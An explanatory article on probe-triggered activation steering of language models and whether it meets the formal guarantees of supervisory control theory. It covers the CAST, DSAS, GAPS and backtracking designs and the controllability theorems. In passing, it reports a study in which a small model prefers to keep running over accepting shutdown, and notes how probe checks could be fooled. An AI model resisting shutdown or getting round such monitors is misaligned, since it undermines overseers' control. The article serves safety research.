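# Can probe-triggered steering act as a formal supervisor of language model generation?

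## Language models, probes, steering and the idea of a supervisor

Probe-triggered steering intervenes in a language model while it generates text. A probe, usually a very small classifier, reads the numbers that the model computes internally at each step. When the probe's output crosses a threshold, a second component changes those numbers, which changes the text that follows. Developers want this mainly for safety. For example, if a model begins to help someone break into a computer network, the probe should detect this mid-answer, and the steering should turn the rest of the answer into a refusal.

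Supervisory control theory comes from a different place. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded it in the early 1980s as a branch of control engineering for systems that move by discrete events, such as factory lines and traffic networks. Its theorems settle when an outside supervisor can keep such a system away from forbidden behaviour, and when no supervisor could. A probe that switches steering on looks a good deal like a supervisor, since it watches a process and intervenes when something seems about to go wrong. Whether the resemblance is close enough for any of the theorems to apply is a harder matter, and it turns on details of how language models work. (The phrase "supervisory control" also names a human-factors idea about people overseeing automated machines, which is how Toxtli and Li (2026), in *Supervisory Control Theory for LLM Revision*, use it, and which is not meant here.)

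### How a language model writes

A language model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens are called the prefix, and they include both the user's message and what the model has written so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The program picks one of them, say "all", adds it to the prefix and runs the model again, and now "the" has a probability of .77. The program repeats these steps until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

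Between the prefix and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL, an older and fairly small model). Each layer then adds something to that vector. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the vector after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

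The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward term works on each position by itself. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations, one for each position at each layer, so a 32-layer model produces 32 new ones with each token.

The summary of the procedure in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) includes two facts that matter for intervening in it. First, attention is the only operation that mixes positions, and a mask stops it from using later positions, so a change to the activations at one position can affect what the model computes at that position and later ones, but not at earlier ones. Second, the model needs one full pass through its layers for each token it writes. A device that reads activations can therefore take a new reading and intervene at every token.

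After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix and obtains one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

Softmax never gives a token zero probability, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. In the example above, the logits were 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Lowering the logit of "that" from −0.5 to −5 would reduce its probability from 8 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. Making the probability exactly zero requires removing the token from the list before the draw, which is called masking.

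The program must then choose a token. Jurafsky and Martin note that always taking the most probable one makes for generic and repetitive text, and that the usual method is to sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Developers adjust the sampling with a temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from .44 to .59, and at 0.1 it reaches .95. (Some samplers also discard the least likely tokens, which reduces their probabilities to zero, but this selection is by rank, not meaning.) With sampling, the same prompt leads to different replies on different occasions. A claim about what a model will write is therefore a claim either about all the texts it could produce or about how probable some of them are.

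### Reading activations with a probe

Activations carry information about much more than the next token, and a probe is a cheap way to get at some of it. The linear probe, the simplest and most common kind, consists of a single vector w of the same length as the activation h. Its score is the dot product

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

and the probe fires when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose activations had only three numbers, with h = (2, −1, 0.5) and w = (1, 0, 2). The score is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and with a threshold of 2 the probe fires.

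The vector w comes from labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind does this for requests that would help a cyberattack. DeepMind runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, saves the activations from a layer near the middle, and fits a classifier that tells the two groups apart. When a new prompt scores above the threshold, the system can launch a countermeasure instead of continuing to generate. Google has put probes like this into the public versions of Gemini. They are cheaper than having a second language model read every conversation, which could double the cost of running the first, because they use activations that the first model has already computed.

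Kramár and colleagues studied probes that monitor the user's input. A probe can also monitor the model's output. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes one that scores every token during the same forward pass that processes it, so an alert can come while there is still time to steer the model toward a safe response.

Someone has to choose the probe's threshold, and a lower one catches more attacks but also interrupts more innocent people. The choice is especially hard with cyberattacks, because harmful requests look very much like the ordinary work of people who defend networks. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless prompts unrelated to cybersecurity. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A probe's score is evidence about a property, learned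 from a particular set of examples, and it can be less reliable on inputs that differ from those examples.

### Changing activations by steering

Additive steering, the standard form, replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a steering vector and α sets how hard to push. The later layers then carry on from h′ as if the model had computed it unaided. A negative α pushes away from whatever v stands for.

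The vector v is usually a difference of averages. In a typical version, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) averages the activations over 50 texts that show the wanted trait and over 50 that lack or oppose it, then subtracts the second average from the first. The resulting vector points from the average without the trait to the average with it, and the program adds a multiple of this vector at each generation step.

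The technique in this form dates from *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which showed that a single pair of prompts was enough. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while the model continued the words "I hate you because". The model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." In another test, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer put wedding words into more than 90% of the model's continuations, against about 2% without it. The paper credits earlier work that also changed activations. Dathathri and colleagues (2020) used a classifier to perturb them, and Subramani and colleagues (2022) used optimisation to search for each new steering vector, a step that Turner and colleagues removed.

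People sometimes use the same vector as both probe and steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this practice on three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with truthfulness and sentiment as the properties. They built a graded series of directions from a good detector to the plain difference of averages, and compared their steering effects at equal disturbance to unrelated text, so that no direction could do better just by being applied more strongly. The best detector was not the best direction for steering, which worked better with directions nearer the difference of averages in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and property tested. This is because a good detector gives little weight to directions along which texts of the same class differ a lot, since a reading there says little about the class, while the difference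 of averages ignores that variation.

So w and v are in general different vectors, but a simple equation links them. Steering changes the probe's score by a known amount:

w·h′ = w·h + α(w·v)

In the three-number example, steering with v = (−1, 1, 0) and α = 2 changes the activation to (0, 1, 0.5) and lowers the score from 3 to 1, safely below the threshold. As long as w·v is not zero, some α will bring the score to any chosen value. This always holds, by arithmetic, but it concerns only one vector at one layer. The reader sees the text, not that vector, and the remaining layers, the softmax and a random draw come between the two.

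### What a supervisor does

A stretch of single railway track has a gate at its entrance to ensure that two trains are never on it together. When one train enters, the gate closes, and the event "second train enters" cannot happen until the first has left. The gate forbids only that event and does not drive the trains or restrict anything else they do.

The gate cannot stop a train that has already passed it. It also cannot stop a heavy train that is 200 metres away and needs a kilometre to stop, which would just break through it. The railway has to hold that train earlier, while it can still stop. Much of supervisory control theory works out this observation precisely, including an exact condition, called controllability, for when it is possible to hold things back early enough.

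Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recount how the theory developed. Its designers built it on finite automata, which are simple state machines, and an anonymous reviewer told them that these "have no place in control engineering." The theory calls the system under supervision the "plant", which here is the trains on the track. The designers divided the plant's events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which may occur whenever the plant is in a state that allows them. They chose the word "supervisor" for an agent that disables events, to distinguish it from a conventional controller, which forces them. They also saw that safety alone is too easy a goal, since a gate that never opens prevents every collision. They therefore asked for the supervisor that forbids as little as possible while keeping the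 plant within its specification, the set of permitted event sequences.

*Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, 2024) gives a slightly richer example. A warehouse robot takes books from a shelf to a drop-off point and must stay out of an area where people work. Its events are "move up", "move down" and "move right". At the shelf, "move right" takes it into that area, but elsewhere the same event is harmless and the robot needs it to reach the drop-off point. A supervisor must therefore track the robot's location to decide whether to forbid "move right". It must also let the robot finish the job, which is still possible because the robot can move down from the shelf and then right.

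Cai lists ChatGPT prompting among the natural examples of such event-driven systems. This seems reasonable, because tokens, user messages and tool calls arrive one after another, and some sequences of them are unwelcome. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys broader attempts to regulate these models through their prompts, weights and activations. But it is not obvious that probe-triggered steering fits the strict definition of a supervisor. The gate prevents an event from happening next, whereas additive steering shifts the probabilities of all tokens at once and removes none of them, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. The gate also responds to the train itself, while probe-triggered steering responds to a score that usually correlates with the property of interest.

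### Three kinds of assurance

An engineer who calls a system safe may be making a strong claim or a weak one. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety for robots that learn. At the highest level, the system satisfies its safety constraints at every step. At the middle level, it satisfies each constraint with at least a stated probability. At the lowest level, the design only encourages safety, for instance by penalising violations. A similar division suits language models, except that at the lowest level people usually offer a test result.

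A guarantee for every run means that the forbidden thing does not happen, whatever the user types and whichever tokens the model samples. Only a proof can provide this guarantee, and a proof starts from a description of the system. Brunke and colleagues stress that such guarantees depend on the assumptions in that description. The guarantees cover every run of the system as described, so a railway safety proof that assumes working brakes does not apply to a train without them.

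A probabilistic guarantee allows failures but limits how often they occur. Its strength depends on whether the probability applies to each step or to the whole run. Brunke and colleagues state theirs for each time step, which for text is much weaker than the same probability for a whole reply. If each token is acceptable with probability 0.999 and failures are independent, a 1,000-token reply has only about a 37% chance of containing no failures.

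A measured success rate, such as the 90% for wedding words, is how often a method worked in a test. It is the easiest of the three to obtain and the easiest to overinterpret. If a steering method prevents the bad outcome in all of 300 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That bound is a kind of probabilistic guarantee, but it holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. It doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately picks prompts unlike those in the test.

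An assurance of any of these kinds can be about activations or about text. An assurance about activations might be that, after steering, the vector at layer 14 always lies on the safe side of the probe's threshold. An assurance about text might be that the reply never contains working attack code. The equation for w·h′ suggests that the first may be achievable for every run, but it does not cover the second, which is the one users and regulators care about. We therefore need to determine which of the three assurances probe-triggered steering can deliver for activations, which it can deliver for text, and whether anything proved about activations carries over to text.

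## How probe-triggered steering works during generation

A steering vector that makes a language model refuse harmful requests usually makes it refuse harmless ones too. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which adds a test for whether to steer. Later papers use CAST as a standard comparison, and it is the easiest design to follow through a whole reply.

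### Preparing the vectors and the test

CAST uses two vectors per layer, which the developer extracts in advance. The behaviour vector is the steering vector v. To obtain one for refusal, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer (such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the activations over these openings only. The condition vector c serves as the probe. They extracted it from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, covering 45 categories of harm, and 4,050 harmless instructions, this time averaging over the whole prompt.

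To get the vector, they centred the activations on their common mean and took the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. This direction separates the two groups if the contrast between them is the largest source of variation in the data.

During generation, the program compares the activation h with its projection onto c, meaning the part of h that lies along c. The cosine similarity of the two works out as

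similarity = |c·h| / (length of c × length of h)

This is 0 when h is perpendicular to c, and 1 when h points the same way as c or exactly the opposite way. With h = (2, −1, 0.5) and c = (1, 0, 2), it is 3 / (2.29 × 2.24), or about 0.59. (Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a squashing function, which changes the exact values.)

A grid search chooses which layer to read, where to set the threshold, and whether to steer above or below it. It records each training prompt's similarity to the "harmful" vector at every layer, tries the combinations, and keeps the one with the best F1 score, which balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms. The chosen rules differ widely between models. Qwen 1.5 Chat (1.8 billion parameters) steers when the similarity at layer 8 is above 0.031, and Zephyr Beta when it is above 0.558 at layer 2. Hermes 2 Pro steers when the similarity at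 layer 7 is *below* 0.048, so its harmful prompts are less similar to the "harmful" vector than its other prompts are. The threshold was chosen because it separated the training prompts well, and the similarity does not measure how harmful a prompt is.

### One reply from start to finish

Suppose someone asks Hermes 2 Pro for help breaking into a computer network. The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass. At layer 7, the program calculates the similarity and gets, say, 0.03. This is below the threshold of 0.048, so the program adds the behaviour vectors, multiplied by 1.7, at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24. It keeps adding them in every later pass until the reply ends. If the similarity had been 0.06, the program would not have added the vectors or checked again.

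This trigger can fire only before the model starts writing. In all seven models that Lee and colleagues tested, the layer that checks for harmful prompts comes before the steered layers, so steering can affect even the first token of the reply. Lee and colleagues describe a design that could also respond to generated text, but their implementation checks the condition only in the pass over the prompt. If an innocent-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer, this version of CAST does not intervene.

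The test used 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that four of the models each refused without steering, with steering always on, and with CAST.

| Model | Harmful: none / always / CAST | Harmless: none / always / CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8 / 100 / 90.7 | 0 / 96.4 / 2.2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 98.0 / 83.3 | 1.0 / 91.8 / 2.4 |
| Danube 3 Chat 4B | 46.2 / 77.1 / 69.8 | 0.6 / 46.0 / 1.8 |
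| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | 80.7 / 84.4 / 86.7 | 3.0 / 80.6 / 3.2 |

The results for constant steering help show whether the trigger or the vector caused the failures. On Hermes 2 Pro, constant steering produced a 98% refusal rate, so most of the shortfall under CAST comes from the trigger not firing. On Danube 3, the vector itself was weak, so a perfect trigger would not have helped much.

Two details make the results look somewhat better than they are. Lee and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any of a list of words such as "sorry", "harmful" or "illegal", so a helpful answer with a warning attached could count as a refusal. The harmful training prompts were also variations on prompts from Sorry-Bench, which supplied the harmful test prompts too. The models tested were small ones that were current in 2024. Newer tests, described below,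 use newer models and mostly measure toxicity, a problem that CAST fixes less completely.

### What the model has already written

Steering is delayed when the probe reads the reply as well as the prompt. The activation at a token's position exists only after the program has chosen that token and fed it back into the model, so a probe that reads this activation can influence the next token at the earliest. If the probe reads a later layer than the one the program steers, the steering must wait for the next forward pass, and the model produces one more unsteered token. Tokens produced before the steering starts stay in the prefix and keep influencing the rest of the reply.

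Steering can lag an error by more than one or two tokens, because a probe often needs several words before it has anything to detect. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this delay. Its probes read 24 attention heads (components of the attention term) after every token and estimate the probability that the answer is going wrong. When the average probability passes a threshold, the program deletes the last 10 tokens, rewrites them with steering on, and steers the rest of the reply. The test used Llama 2 7B Chat and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones.

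| When steering starts | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 66.5 |
| From the point of detection | 62.1 |
| From the start, judging by the question alone | 72.6 |
| Ten tokens before the point of detection | 80.6 |

Steering that began when the probe fired was worse than no steering. A plausible reason is that the model had already generated part of a false statement, and steering it towards truth mid-sentence made the answer worse without correcting it. The result comes from one small model on one benchmark, and part of the gain from backtracking came with less informative answers (85.8% against 99.5% without steering). Still, the 18-point difference between the same trigger with and without backtracking is large enough to take seriously.

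The comparison also explains why a check on the prompt suits CAST. A request for attack code is usually easy to recognize, but a question seldom shows whether the model will answer it truthfully. Cheng and colleagues found that their probe's readings for the questions alone clustered between 0.3 and 0.5, too narrow a range to be of much use. Backtracking avoids this limitation, but only if the program withholds the last ten tokens from the reader. It also fails if the probe needs thirty tokens to detect the problem.

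Another way to avoid the delay is to try the steering before the model writes anything. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) tests a very small model in simulated scenarios where it chooses between accepting a shutdown and keeping the process running. When a classifier detects a shutdown scenario and the model prefers to keep running, the program tries up to five steering strengths, starting with the weakest. It accepts the first that changes the answer without moving much probability to tokens other than the two valid answers. If none does, the program keeps the original answer.

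The classifier wrongly fired on 8 of the 96 harmless control scenarios in the held-out set, but none of their final answers changed. Steering changed the answer in only 2 of the 84 held-out cases that called for it. In the other 82, the program let the unwanted answer through, which is its default when steering fails. To enforce a specification, such a check would need to block the answer when no steering strength works.

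### Staying on or deciding again

CAST and the backtracking design both use a latched trigger, which stays on for the rest of the reply once it has fired. A per-token trigger is instead re-evaluated at every token. A false alarm can ruin a whole reply if the trigger is latched, but disturbs only a word or two if it is per-token. However, a per-token trigger can switch off as soon as the probe's reading improves, even if the steering itself caused the improvement. This creates a feedback loop, because steering changes the text, which changes the next reading, which determines whether steering is applied again. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) points out that such loops can oscillate or drift.

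Their paper, from November 2026, compares a per-token trigger that has no memory with one that has a little. Both read the activation's score along the steering direction, and both may steer only a fixed share of the tokens. The memoryless trigger fires whenever the score is below a threshold. The other, CLABS, also keeps a running average of how far the score has fallen short of its target:

average now = (1 − β) × previous average + β × current shortfall

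The system steers at random, with a probability that rises with both the current shortfall and the average. Brief dips therefore lead to less steering than a long drift.

On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the smallest budgets, both triggers had two to three times the effect of steering randomly chosen tokens. For the two emotions tested, fear and sadness, steering about half the tokens with CLABS gave 89 to 92% of the effect of steering all of them. The memory helped most when the budget was small. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the loop is stable, but only for a simplified linear model of how activations respond to steering.

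A running average is a poor memory for a supervisor. If β is 0.1, a lapse 50 tokens ago retains about half a percent of its original weight. CLABS can detect that a reply has been drifting recently, but it keeps no lasting record that a particular event occurred. A latch keeps such a record, but only as a single bit.

### Scaling the strength

A trigger that is either on or off treats a borderline reading like an extreme one. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) makes the strength depend on the reading instead. In this design, by Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, each steered layer has its own probe, whose output g(h) lies between 0 and 1. With additive steering, the rule becomes

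h′ = h + g(h)αv

A token with a reading of 0.9 gets 90% of the full push, and one with a reading of 0.05 gets 5%. The probe's output never reaches exactly 0, so this design always steers, and there is no point at which it switches on. If steering at a lower layer has already moved the activation to the harmless side, the probes at higher layers give lower readings, so the pushes there are weaker.

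The probes need only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences for training. They are trained on the average activation of each sentence, because the tokens that make a sentence toxic aren't labelled, but during generation they score single tokens. A probe that performs well on whole sentences can therefore still be unreliable on individual tokens.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods at the strength that lowered toxicity most without costing more than a fixed amount of general ability. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the toxicity score fell from 29.4% to 14.2% with constant steering, to 11.1% with CAST and to 9.8% when DSAS scaled the same steering vector. On Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 18.5% to 4.5%, 14.1% and 3.5%. CAST did much worse than constant steering on the second model, so a conditional design is not automatically an improvement. DSAS also came out ahead of two other adaptive methods,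 MERA and AlphaSteer. (MERA, LiSeCo and BarrierSteer set the strength by a condition on where the activation should end up.)

The advantage of DSAS does not extend to every task. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) tested it on eleven tasks, including mathematics, translation and refusal, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, and it performed about as well as steering with a fixed strength. On Llama 3.1 70B, DSAS and fixed-strength steering averaged 76.6% and 74.4% with one kind of steering vector, and both averaged 76.3% with another. Their own method, which learns the strength at each token and layer from ten example answers per task, reached 88.0% on the same model with the first kind of vector. The gains came mainly from tasks like step-by-step reasoning. For refusing toxic requests, learned and fixed strengths did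 about equally well (94.5% and 95.0%, averaged over four models). A well-chosen fixed strength therefore seems to be enough for refusal, the behaviour developers most often want from a safety trigger, provided the decision to steer is right.

### Steering only some dimensions

All these designs add the whole steering vector, which changes every number in the activation. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, September 2026) changes only some of them. It works on top of CAST or DSAS and adds two gates for each dimension of the activation.

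The first gate is fixed in advance and keeps only the dimensions whose values clearly differ between examples of wanted and unwanted text. The second operates at every generation step. It models each dimension's values as two bell curves, one for wanted and one for unwanted text, and steers the dimension only if its current value is more probable under the curve for unwanted text. Suppose a dimension averages −1 in harmless text and +1 in toxic text, with equal spread. The program would steer it at +0.3 but not at −0.5. The equation from the previous section still gives the change in a probe's score, but some entries of v are now zero, and the set of zeroed entries can change with every token.

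Again with a limit on lost ability, DSAS alone reduced toxic continuations on Gemma 3 4B from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding GAPS reduced them to 0.48%. On Qwen 3 1.7B, DSAS alone reduced them from 6.42% to 4.06%, and adding GAPS reduced them to 2.32%. CAST alone reached 3.70% on Gemma and 3.56% on Qwen, although Fereidouni and colleagues applied it as a per-token gate rather than in its original latched form. Each figure with steering is the best result within the limit across the tested strengths, so a developer who must choose the strength in advance may get slightly worse results.

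The same paper also runs a harder test of whether steering can keep the model off an everyday subject such as football, clouds or babies. With GAPS, the subject still came up about half as often as without steering on Gemma, and about 60% as often on Qwen. That average reduction can be useful in a product, but a supervisor that forbids a subject has to keep it out every time.

### Rules with "or" and "not"

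CAST looks most like a formal supervisor when Lee and colleagues combine conditions into rules. With separate condition vectors for hate speech and legal advice, a developer can write "if hate speech or legal advice, then refuse". This rule triggers a refusal when either similarity passes its threshold. Rules can also use "not", which reverses the comparison. For example, "if not health, then refuse" turns a general model into a health assistant. This rule also blocked categories absent from the training data, including gambling and malware. Restricting a model to one subject worked better when that subject was far from the others in meaning, so restricting it to hate speech was more effective than restricting it to legal opinions.

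The logic is exact, but the conditions are statistical tests, so combining them also combines their errors. If five tests each have a false-alarm rate of 2% and err independently, joining them with "or" gives a false-alarm rate of almost 10%. If a rule uses "not" to refuse whenever a condition is not detected, a missed detection causes a wrongful refusal. Lee and colleagues also found that rules could interfere with each other. The refusals added by one rule became less reliable when another rule removed refusals for different subjects.

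A more basic difference is that these rules have no memory, while a specification covers whole sequences of events. A specification can require, for example, that the model not reveal the account balance until the user has passed the identity check. "Or" and "not" cannot express "until" because they only combine tests on a single state, which in CAST is the state of the model as it reads the prompt. Attention does carry information forward from earlier tokens, so a developer might train a probe to detect whether the identity check took place. But the supervisor would then depend on the model's own record of events, whereas the warehouse robot's supervisor tracks the robot's location itself. A user who tricked the model into treating the check as complete might also get past the probe.

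### The choices in each design

Every design has to settle what to read, when to read it, what counts as firing, what to change and for how long.

| Design | What it reads | When | What fires | What it changes | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST (Lee and colleagues) | Similarity to a condition vector, usually at one layer | Once, on the prompt | Similarity beyond a threshold | Whole activation, several layers | Rest of the reply |
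| Backtracking (Cheng and colleagues) | 24 attention heads | After every token | Average probability above a threshold | Last 10 tokens, then the output of those heads | Rest of the reply |
| CLABS (Eshraghi and colleagues) | Score along the steering direction, plus its recent average | Every token | A random draw, likelier after a shortfall | Whole activation, one layer | One token |
| DSAS (Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues) | A probe at each steered layer | Every token | Nothing; strength follows the reading | Whole activation, many layers | One token |
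| Learned strength (Hsu and colleagues) | Activation at every layer | Every token | Nothing; strength follows the reading | Whole activation, every layer | One token |
| GAPS (Fereidouni and colleagues) | Each dimension at one layer, plus the CAST or DSAS reading | Every token | A value more typical of unwanted text | Selected dimensions, one layer | One token |
| Checked steering (Davaripour) | Activations at three layers, plus the answer's probabilities | Once, before the answer | Classifier above a threshold, and a trial that changes the answer | Whole activation, one layer | One answer |

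## What supervisory control theory proves

Developers judge the designs above mainly by how often they work in tests, whereas supervisory control theory aims for guarantees that hold on every run. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) reduces whether a supervisor exists to a question about sets of event sequences. A small example shows how this works, including cases where no supervisor exists.

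### The plant as a set of event sequences

The theory describes a plant by the events that can happen in it and their possible orders. In its basic form, it ignores timing and probability. A string is a finite sequence of events, and the empty string, ε, means that nothing has happened yet. A language is a set of strings. The language of a plant G, written L(G), contains every string that the plant could produce, including unfinished ones. If a string is in L(G), so are its prefixes, the shorter strings that lead up to it.

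Consider an assistant that handles one request and may send a message while doing so. Four events matter.

| Event | What happens | Can a supervisor prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| u | Private data enters the assistant's context | No |
| s | The assistant starts sending a message | Yes |
| e | The assistant ends without sending | Yes |
| l | The message leaks the private data | No |

Suppose private data can enter only before the assistant acts, and a leak can happen only if the assistant starts a message after that. The plant then has seven strings:

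L(G) = {ε, u, s, e, us, ue, usl}

The string *us*, for instance, means that private data entered the context and the assistant then started a message. Only *usl* is harmful, so the specification K contains the other six:

K = {ε, u, s, e, us, ue}

Most plants have infinitely many strings, which a finite automaton describes compactly. The warehouse robot could move up and down forever, but it can be in only a few locations, and its location determines what it can do next.

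### What a supervisor may do

A supervisor S is a rule that assigns to each string x the set S(x) of events it allows next. This set always includes every uncontrollable event. The supervised language L(S/G) contains the strings that are still possible under this rule:

- ε is in L(S/G).
- xσ is in L(S/G) exactly when x is in L(S/G), σ is in S(x), and xσ is in L(G).

Here σ is any single event and xσ is the string x followed by σ. Any event that the supervisor allows and the plant can produce may happen. (In a variant of the theory, which Tong and Cai (2026) develop in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, the supervisor forces events instead.)

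### Controllability

No supervisor can achieve the K above, which excludes only the leak. Once the assistant has started a message with private data in its context, l may follow, and the supervisor cannot prevent it. The supervisor therefore has to act one event earlier, by disabling s after u. If no private data has entered the context, s is harmless and can stay enabled.

The general condition is controllability. K is controllable if, for every string x in K and every uncontrollable event σ,

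if xσ is in L(G), then xσ is in K.

In their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham write this as KΣuc ∩ L(G) ⊆ K, where Σuc is the set of uncontrollable events and K includes all its prefixes. The K above fails the test at x = us with σ = l. If we remove *us*, we get

K′ = {ε, u, s, e, ue}

which passes. The only uncontrollable event that can follow any of these strings is u at the start, and *u* is in K′. It does no harm that *us* is missing, because s is controllable.

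When the supervisor observes every event, a supervisor with L(S/G) = K exists if and only if K is nonempty, contains every prefix of its strings, and is controllable. If K is not controllable, then after some string in K an uncontrollable event can take the plant out of K, and the supervisor cannot prevent it. If K is controllable, the supervisor can allow, after each string in K, all uncontrollable events and only those controllable events that lead to another string in K. By induction on string length, the plant never leaves K.

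The equality means that nothing outside K can happen and everything in K still can. The first condition is a guarantee for every run, and the second limits how much the supervisor may restrict the plant to enforce the first.

### Finding the largest controllable language

A specification usually fails the test on the first attempt, and the designer then wants to keep as much of it as possible. The method comes from Wonham and Ramadge's *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, which also dates from 1987. It starts with K₀ = K and applies one pruning step, Ω, repeatedly:

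Kⱼ₊₁ = Ω(Kⱼ)

For any language J, Ω(J) contains a string x of K if no uncontrollable event can lead out of J from x or any of its prefixes. The procedure stops when a round removes no strings, so the result is a fixed point of Ω, a language that Ω leaves unchanged.

In the example, the first round removes *us*, because l can follow it and *usl* is not in K₀. The second round removes nothing, so K′ is the answer.

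Now suppose s were uncontrollable. The first round again removes *us*. The second round removes *u*, because its uncontrollable continuation *us* is outside the current set, and also removes *ue*, which extends *u*. The third round removes ε, because u can happen at the start and *u* is no longer in the set. The set is now empty, which means that no supervisor can prevent the leak once the plant is running, so the designer would have to change the plant.

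If an automaton with m states describes L(G) and one with n states describes K, the procedure stops after at most mn rounds, and its running time is polynomial in m and n. Shields in safe reinforcement learning use similar backward reasoning.

The answer is unique because a union of controllable languages is controllable. A string x in the union of two controllable languages K₁ and K₂ belongs to at least one of them, say K₁. Since K₁ is controllable, every uncontrollable continuation of x is in K₁ and therefore in the union. The union of all the controllable languages inside K is thus controllable, and it contains each of them. The corresponding supervisor is maximally permissive, meaning it disables an event only if every safe supervisor would have to disable it at that point.

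The practical difficulty is the number of states. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, joint states. Each added machine multiplies the total, so a procedure that scales well with the number of states can still be impractical for a system of many machines.

### Runs that must finish

A supervisor that disabled both s and e would prevent every leak, and the assistant would never finish anything. To rule this out, the theory marks some strings as completed tasks. Here the completed strings are those in which the assistant has sent a message or ended without one:

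Lm(G) = {s, e, us, ue, usl}

A supervised plant is nonblocking if every string it can produce is complete or can be extended to a complete one. The plant is nonblocking under the supervisor that disables s after u, because the assistant can still end without sending.

If we remove *e*, sending a message is the assistant's only way to finish. The supervisor must still disable *s* after *u*, which leaves the assistant unable to finish. The supervisor can't prevent *u*, because *u* is uncontrollable, so no supervisor for this plant is both safe and nonblocking. The remedy is to change the plant by giving the assistant a way to decline.

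The existence theorem needs an extra condition when runs must finish. Let K now contain only the permitted *completed* strings, and write K̄ for these together with all their prefixes. A nonblocking supervisor whose completed strings are exactly K exists if and only if K̄ passes the controllability test and

K = K̄ ∩ Lm(G)

The equation says that if a permitted run passes through a point at which the plant counts the task as complete, the specification must count it as complete too. A supervisor can prevent events, but in this version of the theory it cannot change what counts as finished. (Some later versions let it do so, and the equation is then unnecessary.)

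In Ramadge and Wonham's example, a cat and a mouse are in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way, and only one of the animals can use it. The supervisor can close every door except one. The animals must never be in the same room, and they must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The two animals have 25 joint positions, but the maximally permissive supervisor needs only two states. When one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other in. It lets the cat roam the rest of the maze, but lets the mouse visit only rooms from which it can get back.

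Combining two nonblocking supervisors can also cause blocking. Suppose one rule disables *s* after *u* to prevent leaks, and a second disables *e* after *u* to ensure a reply to every request that involves private data. The assistant can always finish under either rule alone, but under both it can do nothing after *u*. Ramadge and Wonham prove that two nonblocking supervisors remain nonblocking together if and only if their completed languages do not conflict, meaning that every prefix they share can be extended to a completed string they also share. Here the languages share the prefix *u*, but its only completions are *ue* in the first language and *us* and *usl* in the second.

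The same survey shows why designers still like to work with separate rules. A single supervisor for a small factory with three machines, a buffer and four requirements had 96 states and 302 transitions, but four small supervisors, one per requirement, had the same effect.

### When some events are invisible

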